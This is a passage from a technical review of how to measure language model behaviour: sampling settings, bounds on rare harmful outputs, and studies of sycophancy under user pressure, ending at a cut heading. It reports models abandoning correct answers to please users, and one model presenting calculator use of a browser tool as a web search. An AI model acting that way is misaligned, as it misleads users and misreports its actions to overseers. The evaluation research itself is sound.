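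Discarding unlikely tokens matters more in long replies. If implausible tokens have a combined probability of 3% at each step, a 500-token reply will almost certainly contain at least one, and the model then continues from it.

The earlier two-option question, where the correct answer started at a probability of 0.90 and the cue had a push of 1.5, shows how the settings change a cue's effect.

| Settings | Wrong answers without the cue | With the cue |
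|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 10% | 33% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 1.2% | 20% |
| Temperature 0.5, top-p 0.95 | 0% | 20% |
| Greedy decoding | 0% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature to 0.5 makes wrong answers rarer, but the cue now multiplies their rate by about 16 instead of 3. With top-p sampling added, the model never gives the wrong answer without the cue, but gives it a fifth of the time with the cue. Greedy decoding hides the cue's effect on this question, but exaggerates it on the question where the right answer started at 0.70. There, the cue raises the rate of wrong answers from 0% to 100% under greedy decoding, compared with 30% to 66% at temperature 1.

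### When reasoning comes before the answer

These calculations fail when a model reasons first, because temperature and top-p then act on every token of the reasoning as well. The probability of an answer becomes

P(answer) = Σ_r P(r) × P(answer | r)

where r runs over every chain of reasoning the model might write. By the time the model reaches the answer slot, the reasoning has often settled the matter, so changing the temperature there would do little.

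Lowering the temperature can make the less common answer more common. Suppose a model has four possible openings for its reasoning. One has a probability of 0.4 and always leads to the wrong answer, while the other three have 0.2 each and always lead to the right one. At temperature 1, the model is wrong 40% of the time. Temperature 0.5 squares and rescales the probabilities of the openings, so the model is wrong 57% of the time, and under greedy decoding it is always wrong. Applying the two-option rule to the 40% figure would predict an error rate of 31% at temperature 0.5, because the rule ignores the separate openings.

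Users may also almost never see the greedy chain of reasoning. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.9 at each of 100 steps, a sampled text will match the greedy one about once in 38,000 tries. Many other texts may reach the same answer, but an evaluator has to sample them to find out.

### Repetition and rare behaviour

If a behaviour has probability p in each of k independent tries, the probability of seeing it at least once is

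1 − (1 − p)^k

A behaviour that occurs in 1% of answers has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 tries and a 95% chance in 300. The tries can come from one persistent user or from many users who each ask once. The same arithmetic applies to leaks after unlearning, which *Leak@k* measures, and to models that refuse a request most of the time.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, asked five small open models 313 harmful questions without disguising them. For each question, they took one greedy answer and 10,000 samples at temperature 1. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful greedy answer to 1.6% of the questions but at least one harmful sample on 74.0%. For Qwen2.5-7B the figures were 1.6% and 63.9%, and for Olmo-3-7B they were 0.3% and 17.9%.

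With so many samples, the judge's mistakes matter too. Another language model decided which answers were harmful, and if it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one sample on 63% of the questions by mistake. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge's error rate was well below that, at least on Olmo's answers. Still, a single mistake can add a question to the share with at least one harmful sample, but it has less effect on the question's estimated rate of harmful answers.

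Finding no failures doesn't show that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of 300 clean samples in a row is (1 − p)^300. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound, at 95% confidence, is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

A run of 300 samples without a failure is compatible with about 10,000 failures in a million uses. If a behaviour occurs s times in n samples, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its rate is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and n − s. One failure in 300 samples gives a bound of about 1.6%. With no failures, the bound is close to 3/n, so ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 samples without a failure.

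The bound also applies only to the prompts sampled. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the questions in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more likely to elicit harmful answers. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. Sampling the original wording 10,000 times would have missed this, so an evaluator needs to know how the rate varies across prompts.

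### From a small test to a large deployment

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed a way to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. They begin with each query's elicitation probability, meaning the chance that a sampled reply to it shows the behaviour. If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to p_n and each receives one reply, the chance of at least one failure is

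1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_n)

This can be high even if every individual probability is low, but often a few queries account for most of the risk. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast how high the largest probabilities will be in a bigger set of queries. They convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores in the test. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maxima, suggests that at the top of many distributions the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line:

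log(share of queries above ψ) = aψ + b

They fit this line and extend it to the score that only one query in n should exceed. For example, suppose the highest probability is 10⁻⁸ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent halves when the number of queries grows tenfold, so extending the line gives about 10⁻² among 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹ among 100,000.

The queries in the main experiment asked for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers tested two Claude models and their base versions. When they used only 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten. Across all the test and deployment sizes they tried, 72% came within a factor of ten and 34% were too low. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have missed by factors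 in the thousands on average. Most of these large errors involved very small probabilities, because the researchers had measured the probability of one exact sentence of instructions, which they could compute without sampling.

In a smaller experiment, they sampled 100 to 500 replies per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether any query would produce the keyword more than half the time. The deployments they simulated were at most 1,000 times the size of the test, and the test and deployment queries always came from the same source.

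Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show two ways the forecast can fail. The top scores may not follow a straight line, or the test may lack a rare kind of query that causes the worst failures. In one of their experiments, optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. They also measured the probability that a reply to real user prompts marked as toxic began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, by a factor of about 60 in one case they chose to illustrate a large error. They propose fine-tuning the model to make its risks easier to forecast, which helps a developer but not an outsider assessing the model as it is.

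Angell and colleagues address a different weakness, the use of one exact sentence to stand for all harmful replies. They use importance sampling to estimate the rate of harmful replies directly. They alter a model's internal activations to make harmful replies more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. A reply that is 1,000 times as likely from the altered model counts as a thousandth of a failure. About 500 samples can then estimate a rate of one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would contain no failures 95% of the time. The method also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts, though the researchers tested only 20 questions for each. It requires access to the model's weights, and they haven't yet tried it on models that reason before answering.

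Developers with access to real conversations can estimate rates more directly. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations between users and earlier OpenAI models, removed the last reply, and had a new model write another. After release, they compared the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour with their predictions. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the predictions were off by a median factor of 1.5 across several releases. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue. They beat that assumption mainly on behaviours whose rates had changed substantially.

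Even this method can miss very rare behaviour. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice a new kind of misbehaviour if it appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 sampled replies. They could then expect to catch misbehaviour that occurred at a rate of about 0.003% or more, because at that rate it would appear 20 times on average and have only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times.

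### The costs of sampling

Estimating a cue's effect takes many samples even when the behaviour isn't especially rare. On the question that started at 0.99, a push of 1.5 raises the rate of wrong answers from 1% to 4.3% at temperature 1. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about 360 samples with the cue and 360 without. For 1,000 such questions, that comes to 720,000 replies, compared with 2,000 for a greedy flip count. An evaluator who wants only the average effect over all the questions needs far fewer samples per question. Judging the replies adds to the cost. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, ran its translation task only once, at temperature zero, because three further runs at the default temperature would have roughly quadrupled the task's cost.

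A rate also depends on the settings and surroundings in which the evaluator measured it. Williams and colleagues made their largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later observed 35.2. Most of their large errors came from differences between the test system and the live one. The largest mismatches remained even when they resampled GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, which kept the model and the prompts the same.

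Evaluators can't always set the temperature. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) lists 33 of 205 models as having no working temperature control, including OpenAI's GPT-5 family and Anthropic's models from Opus 4.7 onward. One answer from such a model is a single random draw, so an answer that changes when a cue is added may have changed by chance.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove all randomness. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation in online services to batching, in which a server processes several users' requests together. The size of the batch affects the order of the additions, so a user who sends the same prompt twice can get different logits because other people were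 using the service. In a test for *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the open model Qwen3-8B answered one prompt with greedy decoding, and its reply changed from the 58th token onward when the prompt ran in a batch of eight instead of alone. The reply stayed the same in three larger batches, so the test shows that such changes happen but doesn't establish how often.

The changes occur where two tokens are almost equally probable, and an early difference can grow more over a long chain of reasoning. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that evaluators who run a model themselves can nearly eliminate these changes by using 32-bit numbers, though this takes more memory and computing time. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) repeated each of its tests 50 times and found that the token probabilities also varied, so reading probabilities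 instead of answers doesn't avoid the problem.

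## Sycophancy: does an unchanged answer mean an uninfluenced model?

A count of flipped answers cannot distinguish a model that gives the user's view little weight from one that is strongly influenced but favored its original answer by too large a margin to flip. This matters in use because the second model will flip on harder questions, where its margin is smaller. De Marez and colleagues and Yao and colleagues therefore measured the margin and the user's influence separately, on open models whose log-odds they could read.

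### Thirteen kinds of pressure

De Marez and colleagues tested 56 models from six families, with between 0.3 and 32 billion parameters. Each question offered the correct answer and one plausible wrong answer, and they averaged the results over both orders of the options. They kept an item for a model only if the model preferred the correct answer without a cue and produced it at least once in 20 free-response attempts. Testing the remaining items with each of 13 cues gave about 147,000 observations.

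Eight of the cues endorsed the wrong answer. The other five added a social detail, such as the user's claim to be a professor, without endorsing any answer.

| Cue | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| An expert argues for the wrong answer | 55% |
| The user is very sure of it | 47% |
| A random person vouches for it | 46% |
| The user offers a reward for it | 33% |
| Most people are said to favour it | 21% |
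| The user suggests it but is very unsure | 17% |
| Each of the five cues that endorse no answer | under 1% |

The rates for the two intermediate levels of certainty were 24% and 34%. The cues ranked in much the same order across models, although the rates differed widely.

### What instruction tuning changed

Instruction tuning, in this study, means all the training that turns a base model into an assistant. De Marez and colleagues compared 23 base models with the tuned versions of the same size, using only items on which both versions preferred the correct answer. The flip condition then splits the difference between the two versions into two parts:

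difference in log-odds with the cue = difference in margin − difference in push

Tuning raised the margin by a median of 10.75, which multiplies the odds of the correct answer by about 47,000. It also increased the push by a median of 2.67. The flip rate fell from 23.3% to 16.3%, a modest drop given how much the odds changed. Flips depend on the items closest to the threshold, and a median gives little information about those items.

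The 28,704 paired observations come from only 87 questions, so the drop is less certain than their number might suggest. Resampling the questions gave a drop between 5.2 and 8.9 percentage points. Resampling the pairs of models left even the direction of the change uncertain, because tuning helped most large models and harmed some small ones. The tuned version was more robust in 17 of the 23 pairs when each model was judged by the cue that worked best on it. Five of the six exceptions had four billion parameters or fewer. Among the models below seven billion parameters that tuning harmed, it raised the flip rate by a median of 42 points.

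### The scale of the logits

Most of the extra push of 2.67 comes from a difference in scale, rather than from tuning making the models easier to influence. The standard deviation of the tuned models' margins was 3.9 times that of the base models'. A model with more widely spread logits has larger log-odds throughout, including larger responses to a cue. If tuning did nothing except multiply every logit by 3.9, the shift in log-odds caused by a cue would also be 3.9 times as large.

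| Question | Margin | Push | Log-odds with the cue | Flip | Wrong answers at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, before tuning | 2.0 | 1.50 | 0.50 | no | 38% |
| A, after tuning | 7.8 | 5.85 | 1.95 | no | 12% |
| B, before tuning | 1.0 | 1.50 | −0.50 | yes | 62% |
| B, after tuning | 3.9 | 5.85 | −1.95 | yes | 88% |

The margins and the push have both grown, but greedy decoding gives the same answers as before. The multiplication works like lowering the temperature to about 0.26, so sampling gives the right answer more often on question A and the wrong answer more often on question B.

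To remove the effect of scale, De Marez and colleagues divided each model's shifts by the standard deviation of its own margins. After scaling, the tuned models shifted 0.15 standard deviations less than the base models, but the 95% interval ran from 0.19 more to 0.49 less, so the study detected no gain in resistance. Scaling also reduced the increase in margin, to 1.10 standard deviations, but the increase remained clear. The tuned models kept more answers because they had started with larger leads. Among models of up to two billion parameters, tuning increased the scaled shift by a median of 0.91 standard deviations, which helps to explain why it harmed some of them.

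The correction can make a cue's push look too small, because it divides by the spread of the margins, which can also widen when a model has learned some answers much better than others. This error would make the tuned models look less influenced than they are, so it cannot explain why they show no clear gain. Raw log-odds are still the right scale for predicting a flip, because the answer flips at zero however wide the spread is. The scaled version measures whether a cue carries more or less weight relative to the model's other preferences.

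### Improvements without fewer flips

De Marez and colleagues conclude that counting flipped answers conceals the benefit of scale. Under pressure, the log-odds of the correct answer were higher for the largest base model in each family than for the smallest on 81% of the paired observations, but the base models' flip rates were not significantly related to size.

The way they grouped the items was partly responsible. They sorted each model's items into quarters by that model's own margins, so a large model's least certain quarter may not contain the same questions as a small model's. On matched items, the larger models kept 716 answers that the smaller ones gave up, and gave up 129 that the smaller ones kept. These are also counts of flips, so an evaluator without access to log-odds could have found the improvement by pairing the items.

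Bribery produced the opposite error, because anyone who judged by the median shift would greatly overestimate how much tuning protects users from this cue. When the prompt offered a reward for the wrong answer, the tuned models' log-odds for the correct answer were higher than the base models' by a median of 7.19, but their flip rate was only 0.7 percentage points lower. Out of 3,588 paired observations, the tuned models kept 327 answers that the base models gave up and gave up 301 that the base models kept, a net gain of 26. If an item's log-odds under the bribe rise from 5 to 12, that can raise the median, but it doesn't prevent a flip, since the model already favored the correct answer at 5.

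The nearly constant flip rate is also misleading, because tuning changed the outcome on 628 observations, more than one in six. It changed which answers a bribe could flip but had little effect on how many. Tuning helped more against the other kinds of pressure, lowering the flip rate by 9.1 points when the user stated a belief and by 6.3 points when the cue cited other people. Tuning would therefore appear to do almost nothing on a benchmark that used only bribes.

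### Comparison at equal margin

Yao and colleagues looked for the stage of training at which sycophancy appears. They tested 13 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from five lineages with seven or eight billion parameters. Each lineage ran from a base model to the released assistant, and some included the stages in between, supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and preference optimisation (training on judgements about which of two answers is better). The checkpoints answered questions from four multiple-choice datasets, first with no cue and then with each of 40 cue wordings, which named either the correct option or a wrong one.

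Post-training, the stages after the base model, made the models much surer of their answers, multiplying the top option's median lead over the second by between 2 and 20. For the most part, accuracy rose far less. On the exam benchmark MMLU, the OLMo-2 base model answered 56% of the questions correctly and its released version 57%.

To allow for this, Yao and colleagues took the questions each model answered correctly and sorted them into five equal groups by margin over the wrong option that the cue would name. They then plotted each group's push and flip rate against its median margin, which lets readers compare two models at the same margin. Comparing the surest fifth of one model with the surest fifth of another would not be enough, because those margins can differ severalfold. A larger model can also have a smaller median margin. In the plain prompt format, the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1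 base model had a median margin of 3.5 in log-odds, while the released 8-billion-parameter version had 5.0.

The sentence "I think the answer is B" pushed the released models at least as much as it pushed their base models. The released models flipped less often because they had larger margins between their preferred answer and the alternatives. Larger margins make a model harder to mislead, but also harder to correct when it is wrong.

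Matching the margins does not remove the problem of scale, though. If post-training stretched all the logits, a margin of 4 might be among the largest in the base model and among the smallest in the released version. A comparison in raw log-odds shows whether the same cue would flip answers with the same margin. An evaluator who wants to know whether training changed the cue's relative weight would need to repeat the comparison with margins and pushes scaled for each model.

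### A professor, a stranger and a bare mention

The push also differs by source, in an order that was present before post-training. Yao and colleagues chose ten pairs of cues to compare, such as a professor's statement and one from a stranger who is nearly always wrong. Across five pairs of released and base models and four datasets, both models ranked the two cues in the same order in 196 of 200 cases.

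Post-training widened some of the differences. In the base models, a professor's statement or the user's own opinion shifted the log-odds toward an option by about 1 more than a sentence that merely mentioned it. This advantage was 2 to 4 in the released versions of OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but stayed about the same in the Llama-3.1 lineage. Because the margins also grew, some of this widening may reflect the stretched scale rather than greater deference to professors.

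The bare mention, "One of the listed options is B", endorses nothing, but it pushed the models toward B between half as much and fully as much as a professor's statement did, and between a third and three quarters as much as a user who insisted on B. For the base models, a stranger described as nearly always wrong had about the same push as the bare mention. An evaluator who measures the push relative to a prompt with no added sentence is therefore combining the effect of the letter's appearance with the effect of the endorsement. Subtracting the push of the bare mention leaves the part due to the endorsement.

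### After the model has answered

In all these tests the cue came before the model's answer. Yao and colleagues also let the model answer first and then had the user reply "I think the answer is B". The post-trained models switched to the named option on 61% to 100% of the questions they knew when the cue came as a reply, compared with 12% to 52% when it was in the original prompt.

A large margin also gave less protection than usual when the cue came as a reply. In the original prompt, the cue flipped only a few per cent of the most certain fifth of answers. As a reply, it flipped all of them in every post-trained OLMo-2 checkpoint, nearly all in the released Mistral and Llama-3.1 models, and between a third and three quarters in the Tülu-3 models, which another team had trained from the Llama-3.1 base. The released Qwen2.5 model was the exception, as the cue flipped most of its least certain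 answers but only about a quarter of its most certain ones.

These flips reveal an influence that nothing in the single-turn shifts suggested. The released Mistral model had a median lead of 14 to 16 in log-odds when it answered in chat format. A reply that flipped nearly all of its answers must therefore have shifted the log-odds of a typical answer by at least that much from their value in the original prompt.

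Yao and colleagues call this compliance because, they argue, a model weighing evidence would give up its uncertain answers more readily than its certain ones. The flip rates cannot fully establish compliance. If a model flips every answer, the push exceeded every margin, but a very large push of constant size would produce the same result. That explanation fits the Llama-3.1 base model less well, since it flipped about half of its answers at every margin. Measuring the log-odds at the second answer would show how the push varied.

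The flips were more informative here because they came from a conversation, but researchers can take graded measurements in a conversation too. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) read a model's probabilities at both its first and its second answer. They asked Gemma 3 12B for the latitudes of cities, then gave it advice attributed to another language model. The prompt showed Gemma's first answer in some runs and replaced it with "xx" in others. Seeing its first answer made Gemma less likely to change its mind (13.1% of cases, compared with 32.5% when the answer was hidden), which makes it more surprising that the assistants in the other study abandoned their answers so readily.

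The effect of a reply also varies between models. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested five models that handle images as well as text, and found that plainly stating a wrong answer produced sycophantic answers in 57.9% of cases within a single turn and 51.7% over several turns.

### Where the compliance comes from

The pattern was different when the user objected without naming an alternative, replying "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". The base models that Yao and colleagues could test mostly kept their answers, except Qwen2.5 on its less certain ones. The released models abandoned more than half of their least certain answers and between 6% and 52% of their most certain ones. Yao and colleagues conclude that models defer to claims in the prompt because of pretraining and give way in conversation because of post-training.

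Other studies dispute both parts. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave base models and their tuned versions the same prompts with seven kinds of cue. The Llama-3.1 base model flipped 11 answers, and the tuned version flipped about 5,950. In three other families, the base model also flipped less than 4% as many answers as the tuned model, but the Qwen2.5 base model flipped more than its tuned version. The researchers concluded that post-training largely creates the susceptibility to these cues.

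Yao and colleagues reply that flip rates don't separate the push from the margin. That is true, but it can't explain this result, because base models have smaller margins and should flip more often, as they did in Yao and colleagues' own single-turn tests. The two teams' flip results therefore conflict even before the push is measured. One possible reason is that Gupta, Zhang and colleagues compared the number of flips rather than the share of initially correct answers that flipped. A base model that answered few of their prompts correctly would have had few correct answers to flip. Running both sets of prompts on the same checkpoints, and reporting how many answers were correct at first, would show whether this or the wording of the prompts caused the difference.

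Huang and Cai (2026) challenge the claim about conversation more broadly in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, which tests 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages. They wrote the model's first verdict on a moral question themselves, then compared its response when the user disagreed with its response to a neutral remark. In OLMo-3 7B, an opposing opinion raised the probability of a flip by 24 percentage points at the end of the first stage of pretraining, and by 59 points soon after the developers added instruction-like text to the training data, still before post-training. Across 29 lineages, the median change in this effect between the base and released models was only 11 points, and the effect could increase or decrease.

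The difference in design may explain some of the disagreement. Yao and colleagues counted only answers the model had chosen itself and got right. Huang and Cai ran every question with both verdicts, so in one of the two runs the user usually argued for the verdict the model already preferred. A model can easily give up a verdict it didn't prefer and still be unwilling to abandon its own view.

Huang and Cai also found that models with similar averages could yield to the user on different questions, even when they shared a base model. In one case, the narrator had put peanuts in a friend's cookies because the friend was allergic to nuts. The user's opposing opinion raised the flip probability from 0.12 to 0.94 in Hermes-3 and from 0.49 to 0.60 in Meta's own assistant, both built on the Llama-3.1 8B base. Both probabilities crossed one half, so each change would count as one flip, but the shift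 in log-odds was about 4.7 for Hermes-3 and 0.4 for Meta's assistant.

Whether the user names an alternative answer may matter more than whether the user speaks before or after the model answers. Chen, Ying and colleagues looked for the attention heads through which a user's opinion reached a model's answer (*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, 2026). Attention heads are the components that carry information between positions in the text. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, eight of the ten most influential early heads were the same whether the user named a wrong answer in the original prompt or in a reply. When the reply expressed only doubt, four of the ten were the same.

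Huang and Zhang found a similar division in commercial models. When ten models gave free-form replies to moral questions, their ranking by how far a stated opinion moved them was almost uncorrelated with their ranking under a challenge that named no verdict (average rank correlation −0.01). GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion than when the user said nothing, but only 4.7 points more often after a mild challenge.

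### Larger models and open-ended answers

Neither of the two main studies covers the largest current models or answers that follow written reasoning. For closed models, Huang and Zhang used the agreement among 21 sampled answers in place of a margin. An opposing opinion raised the rate at which Claude Sonnet 5 changed its verdict by 91.7 percentage points on the ten questions where its samples were most divided, and by 17.5 points on questions where all 21 agreed. Most questions had unanimous samples, so they still accounted for about half of the total effect in the three models that opinions influenced most. Claude Opus 5 showed no such effect on either the divided or the unanimous questions, which is better evidence of resistance than a low flip rate on easy questions would be.

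Sampling can measure only small margins. Twenty-one identical answers are compatible with a 13% chance of the other answer, a margin of only 1.9. At a margin of 5, the rival answer appears about once in 150 samples, and at a margin of 10, about once in 22,000. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) took 200 to 500 samples per condition from small reasoning models and found a roughly constant shift in log-odds. But even 500 samples are too few to measure a margin much above 7, so they could not measure the median gain of 10.75 that De Marez and colleagues found.

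Differences between closed models are therefore hard to interpret. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) used questions on which the user was right half the time. They found that Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 78%. They point out that such differences could reflect how strongly each model favored its first answer.

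Reading the log-odds before the model reasons would not solve the problem. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) found that in four reasoning models, agreement with the user developed while the model was writing rather than being fixed by the prompt. The effect of reasoning also varies. According to *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), written reasoning protected correct answers more than wrong ones. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) compared three models with reasoning on and off and found that the effect of reasoning on how often correct answers became incorrect differed by model.

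A test that could settle the matter would use a large reasoning model and questions hard enough for its sampled answers to vary. Researchers would sample complete replies with the cue, with a bare mention of the same option, and with neither, both before and after the model commits to an answer. If a model that rarely flips on easy questions flips often on these, its margins on the easy questions had kept the cue from changing its answers. If it rarely flips on the hard questions either, the cue has little influence on it. With an open-weights model, the researchers could also check the sampled rates against log-odds read after each chain of reasoning.

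The same test would have to include open-ended answers, because results from fixed formats carry over unevenly. Huang and Zhang compared free replies with yes-or-no and lettered answers. The formats ranked models similarly when the models faced a stated opinion, with rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.93, but the correlations were only 0.30 to 0.63 for challenges that stated no verdict. A multiple-choice test may therefore be a poor guide to how a model will respond when a user asks whether it is sure.

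## Changes that are not undue influence: noise, mention and reasonable updating

When a model flips its answer or shifts its probabilities after a user states an opinion, the cause may not be sycophancy. The model might have changed its answer anyway, or it might have responded to some other feature of the added sentence. If the user is likely to be right, the model should shift toward the user's answer. An evaluator has to subtract these effects before calling the remaining change a fault, and the subtractions are different for flip counts and probability shifts.

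### Answers that change on their own

Suppose a model is evenly split on a contested question, such as whether to lower the voting age, and samples its answers. If an evaluator asks twice without any cue, the pairs yes–yes, yes–no, no–yes and no–no are equally likely, so the two answers differ half the time. More generally, if the model gives one of two answers with probability p, two independent answers differ with probability

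2p(1 − p)

which is 50% at p = 0.5, 18% at 0.9 and 2% at 0.99. On evenly split questions, a test that compares one sampled answer with the cue and one without would report a flip rate of 50% for a cue that does nothing.

The usual control is to ask again without the cue and subtract that flip rate from the flip rate with the cue. On evenly split questions, this also removes the cue's real effect. If "I think the answer is yes" raises the probability of "yes" from 0.5 to 0.9, independently sampled answers flip half the time with or without the cue, so the subtraction gives zero.

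| Pair of answers | No cue either time | Cue the second time |
|---|---|---|
| No, then yes | 25% | 45% |
| Yes, then no | 25% | 5% |
| All flips | 50% | 50% |

The total doesn't change, so the difference is zero. An evaluator who counts only changes towards the answer the cue favours gets 45% minus 25%, or 20 percentage points. Huang and Zhang avoid the problem because their user objects to whichever answer is already in the conversation, so every flip is in the direction of the objection.

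This kind of noise affects an average probability shift less than a flip count, because chance changes in opposite directions cancel in the average but each adds one to the count. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), a language model judged the same responses twice under an identical setup. The overall score moved by about a point, but 21.2% of the individual outcomes changed.

In a conversation, the formula overstates the noise, because the model has its earlier answer in context and tends to repeat it. The models Huang and Zhang tested generally changed their answers less often than independent draws would have. But Claude Haiku 4.5 still changed up to 26% of its answers on longer arithmetic problems when the user raised no objection. Huang and Zhang's control therefore deletes only the objection and keeps the earlier answer.

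Even that control can mislead if the first answer was a fluke. When Huang and Zhang put a model's less usual answer into the conversation, an opposing opinion made nine of ten models switch back more often, by 33 to 77 percentage points. The models switched back almost regardless of what the user said, so most of these flips were returns to the model's usual answer. Sampling several first answers and starting from the most common one reduces the problem.

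*Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) applies a stricter rule to a system that looks up documents before answering. It counts a change in the document collection as causing a flip only if every repeated answer with one collection differs from every repeated answer with the other. The study found 40 such flips among 400 questions from one dataset and 5 among 200 from another. With two answers per collection, a model evenly split between two answers would meet this rule by chance one time in eight.

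Repeats are still necessary at temperature zero because of the rounding differences described earlier. A provider may also update a hosted model without notice, as *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) points out. An evaluator who runs all the prompts without the cue one week and all those with it the next could mistake an update for an effect of the cue.

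### Effects of the added text

Adding a sentence to a prompt can change an answer that the model only narrowly favors, even if the sentence expresses no opinion. Repeating the original prompt cannot reveal this effect, so the evaluator also needs to test a neutral sentence for comparison. andrejfsantos (2025) made this comparison in *Towards a Science of Evals for Sycophancy*, using a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy fell from 75% to 41% when the prompt began with "I think the answer is" and a wrong option. It fell by only 1 percentage point when the sentence was left unfinished and named no option.

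To test whether the option's name mattered by itself, andrejfsantos put it into an irrelevant story, such as one about a shop called "Answer A", and compared the result with the same story with a neutral name. The option's name accounted for a 12-point drop. Subtracting both effects left 22 of the original 34 points. The exact figure assumes that the effects add, and other models will differ, but Yao and colleagues' bare mentions also moved answers. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) found that one repeated wrong answer with no speaker moved models more than one named speaker did.

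The wording of the question can also add bias. Huang and Zhang asked models whether an action was wrong and, in separate runs, whether it was acceptable. A consistent model answers "yes" to exactly one. Under pressure, models often shifted towards "no" on both questions, and in the largest case the sum of the two "yes" rates fell by 26.4 percentage points. A test that used only one phrasing would record half of this drop, about 13 points, as a change of verdict. Asking both ways and averaging removes most of the bias, except where one of the "yes" rates is already at 0% or 100%.

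### Two confounds in one benchmark

Prompts meant to differ in one way can easily differ in a second, as in SycEval's comparison of early and late objections. The early objections named an alternative answer but the two weaker late ones did not, so Gupta and colleagues added a late objection that did. Comparing the new objection with the original late one isolates the effect of naming an answer, and comparing it with the early one isolates the effect of timing.

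They sampled 20 answers per question and condition at temperature 0.7 and recorded the follow rate, the share of answers that matched the one the user had in mind. The user's answer was wrong on questions the model had first answered correctly and right on the rest. The table gives the effects in percentage points. The last column gives their sum, which SycEval's original comparison would have measured.

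| Model and format | Naming an answer | Objecting early | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | +45.7 | −14.3 | +31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | +48.9 | −33.1 | +16 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | +14.1 | +20.2 | +34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, free-form | +26.8 | −14.4 | +12 |
| Qwen3-4B, free-form | +15.1 | +5.7 (not significant) | +21 |

The original comparison would have made early objections look more effective in all five rows, although in three of them objecting early made the models less likely to follow the user. The free-form tests used SycEval's own questions and grading method. For Llama, naming an answer added 49.5 and 47.5 points at the two weaker strengths but only a few points at the two stronger ones, where SycEval's late objection already named an answer.

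Naming an answer can have a large effect without being harmful. A model can hardly follow a user who hasn't said what the answer is, and much of the increase in the follow rate came from corrections. For Qwen3-4B, the whole effect of naming was an improvement. Naming the correct answer raised the follow rate from 13.8% to 42.4% on multiple-choice questions the model had first got wrong, and naming a wrong answer lowered the rate from 2.0% to 1.0% on those it had got right.

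Gupta and colleagues' other confound was the position of the instruction that makes replies easy to grade. Moving it from the objection to the original question produced the 19-point rise in abandoned answers mentioned earlier, for Qwen2.5-3B on 36 multiple-choice questions. On the same questions, the same move lowered Qwen3-4B's rate of abandoned answers by 7.8 points (p = 0.0059 for the difference between the models). The instruction's wording also differed slightly between the two positions.

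In the free-form test they moved the instruction without changing its wording. The follow rate fell by 5.1 points for Llama and stayed about the same for Qwen3-4B. Llama's right-to-wrong changes fell from 54.7% to 42.8%, while its corrections barely changed, so the follow rate, which combines the two, understated the reduction in harm by more than half. Reply lengths suggest a reason for such effects. In the multiple-choice test, Llama's median reply to the objection was one character long when the instruction was in the objection and 284 characters when it was in the question, so the instruction's position determined whether the model wrote anything before its final answer.

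Measuring probabilities instead of counting answers would not have fixed either confound. If two prompts differ in two ways, the log-odds and the flips both reflect the combined effect.

### When the user's opinion is evidence

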